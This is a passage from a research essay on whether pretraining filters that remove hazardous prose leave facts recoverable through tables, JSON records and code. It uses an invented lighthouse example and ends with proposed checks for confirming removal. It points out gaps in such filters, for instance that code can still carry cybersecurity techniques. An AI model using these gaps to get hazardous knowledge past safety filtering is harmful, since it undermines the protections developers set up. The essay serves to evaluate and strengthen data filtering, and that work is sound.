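Even if a model remembers a public table, the harm may be small, because someone who can find the table can read it or paste it into the prompt. O'Brien's filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Structured copies in the training data therefore matter most when a fact is hard to find or when a person wouldn't know to look for it.

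### Removing a fact, a topic or a skill

The broader the filter, the less prose remains to help a model use a surviving table:

| What the filter removes | Prose that could still help |
|---|---|
| Statements about who designed the Tarnholt Lighthouse | Text about the lighthouse, about Ilse Marovec and about the architects of other buildings |
| Everything about lighthouses | Text about the architects of other buildings |
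| Everything about architecture | Text about similar relations, such as authors and their books |

In the last case, the model would rarely have seen the word "architect" in a sentence. It might still learn from other subjects how to use a labelled record, since training on currencies helped Jang and colleagues' model retrieve capitals when the requests took new forms. Removing the prose on a whole topic therefore probably makes the structured copies much less useful, but not useless.

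O'Brien's filter was broad in this way. It deleted, among other documents, a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament interrupted by the pandemic. Such mistakes waste good training text, but a filter this broad also removes much of the ordinary writing that could give meaning to a leftover record.

Casper and colleagues, two of whom led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, conclude that filtering has worked better for entire areas of science or engineering than for niche scientific topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Neither source compares prose with structured data, so structured copies are only one possible reason for the difference.

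A table can hold a name or a measurement, but it is a poor way to record how to plan a procedure or what to do when it fails. O'Brien and colleagues note that their test measures factual knowledge related to biological risks, not the ability to cause harm, which may take other skills. A leftover table would most help someone who already had those skills and lacked one particular value.

Code is different because a program can itself be a set of working instructions. In cybersecurity, a prose-only filter might remove articles about a technique but leave programs that carry it out. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit skills that attackers and defenders share.

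Structured copies matter least for filters aimed at how a model behaves, because a model is unlikely to learn to insult people from a database of facts. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a classifier to help prevent harmful or toxic output.

### A fact in 200 documents

Suppose 200 documents name Ilse Marovec as the architect of the Tarnholt Lighthouse, an invented building, 190 in prose and 10 as structured data. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used a similar number, 200 to 300 short documents per language, to teach models about each invented subject.

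A perfect text-only filter would remove all 190 prose documents and leave the ten structured copies, or 5% of the original number. A filter that found 98% of the prose would also leave about four prose documents (190 × 0.02 = 3.8). The remaining structured copies would outnumber the remaining prose only if the filter missed more than 38% of the structured copies. If it found 98% of those too, probably none would be left (10 × 0.02 = 0.2). So a developer needs to know what share of structured copies the filter catches, and none of the reports above gives that figure.

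If the filter removes all the prose, the fact becomes structured-only and the model sees it far less often. O'Brien's models trained for about 131,000 steps. If the documents were spread evenly over such a run, the fact would appear about every 660 steps before filtering and every 13,000 steps afterward.

At the same batch size, that is far longer than the 100-step gaps over which Chang and colleagues saw some forgetting. Nobody has measured how long a gap is too long for structured data. But Jang and colleagues' models needed only about eleven exposures in a short training run. Ten exposures could therefore be plenty or almost useless, depending on how much other text comes between them.

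In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) come closer to the situation in the example. They filled a fixed biography template with details from a database and added each biography to ordinary web text between 0 and 256 times. The training sets had 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Models memorised text better when it made up a larger share of the training set, so they should memorise a biography with ten copies less well when trained on the larger set.

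Timing also mattered, because models could forget text that appeared only early in training. A model would recall a fact more easily if developers added a database with ten copies of it near the end of training rather than at the start. But these biographies were text written from a template, so Wei and colleagues' results don't show how well a model would learn raw records.

If the ten structured copies are identical, they might be reduced to one, because developers often remove duplicates before training, as O'Brien's team and Beam's developers did. All ten could remain if the same row appears in ten otherwise different files. Even then, if the architect comes late in that row, the model might complete the row but fail to answer a question, as with the fixed biographies. Ten copies of a labelled triple would probably work better.

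Suppose instead that the ten copies vary, with three table rows in different column orders, three JSON records, two triples and two Python constants. Removing duplicates would probably leave all ten, and the model couldn't rely on a single sequence of values. However, each format would occur only two or three times. If the JSON records identify the lighthouse only as 4471, just seven of the ten copies connect its name to Ilse Marovec.

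Varied copies are probably better for answering questions, but the evidence is weak for so few exposures. Variety helped the biography models after hundreds of exposures, but it made little difference after ten in Chang and colleagues' experiment. No experiment gives the probability that a model would name Ilse Marovec in either case. The evidence suggests that the model would be more likely to recall her name in the format of the surviving records than in answer to a question, and that practice with other buildings would help it answer the question.

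### Checking that a fact is gone

The English-Persian study by Oji and colleagues offers a good model for checking that training data no longer contains a fact. They took a model trained on English, continued its training on different versions of a Persian text collection, and asked it in Persian to pick each correct fact from five similar options:

| Persian text removed | Share removed | Correct in Persian |
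|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences that named none of the tested subjects or objects | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences that named both the subject and the object | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences that named the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |

Removing random text made no real difference, so the drop in the last row must come from losing text about the subjects. To check whether any Persian evidence remained, the researchers looked at facts that the model got wrong in English, since it could hardly have carried these over from English. When they removed the sentences naming both subject and object, the model still got 30.1% of these facts right in Persian. When they removed every sentence naming the subject, it got 24.4% right, about the same as a model with no Persian training (24.1%).

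Oji and colleagues think the model had been combining information from separate sentences. A search within single sentences could also miss facts in structured data, where the name may be in one record and the value in another. They also searched for different forms of each name, so two forms of "Einstein" and five Persian forms of "physics" gave them ten pairs.

Removing every mention of a subject isn't always practical. Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft alone would have taken about 6% of the Persian text with them, so the researchers chose less common subjects. A developer who can't choose the subject could combine several narrower checks:

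1. Search for the subject and the value together in any format. The search should cover whole documents, including tables and code, and allow for different spellings, units and identifiers. If a record mentions site 4471 and Ilse Marovec, look for another record that connects 4471 to the Tarnholt Lighthouse. Search the text after extraction, because that is what the model trains on.
2. Measure the filter's accuracy separately for each format. One way is to take prose documents that the filter catches, rewrite them as tables, JSON and code, and see how many it still catches. Real examples are also necessary, since generated documents misled Chen and colleagues. The tool in *Organize the Web* (2025), which labels web pages by topic and format, could help find them.
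3. Test the model with structured prompts as well as ordinary questions. These could include a table row that stops just before the value, an unfinished triple and a line such as "Architect of Tarnholt Lighthouse:".
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model briefly on the same relation for other subjects, then ask again. Do the same with a control model trained without the structured copies.

The last check would ideally involve training a second large model, which few developers will want to pay for. Searching the data and testing the filter on rewritten documents would cost much less. O'Brien and colleagues have published data, models and filtering code, so outside researchers could try both on *Deep Ignorance* without training anything.
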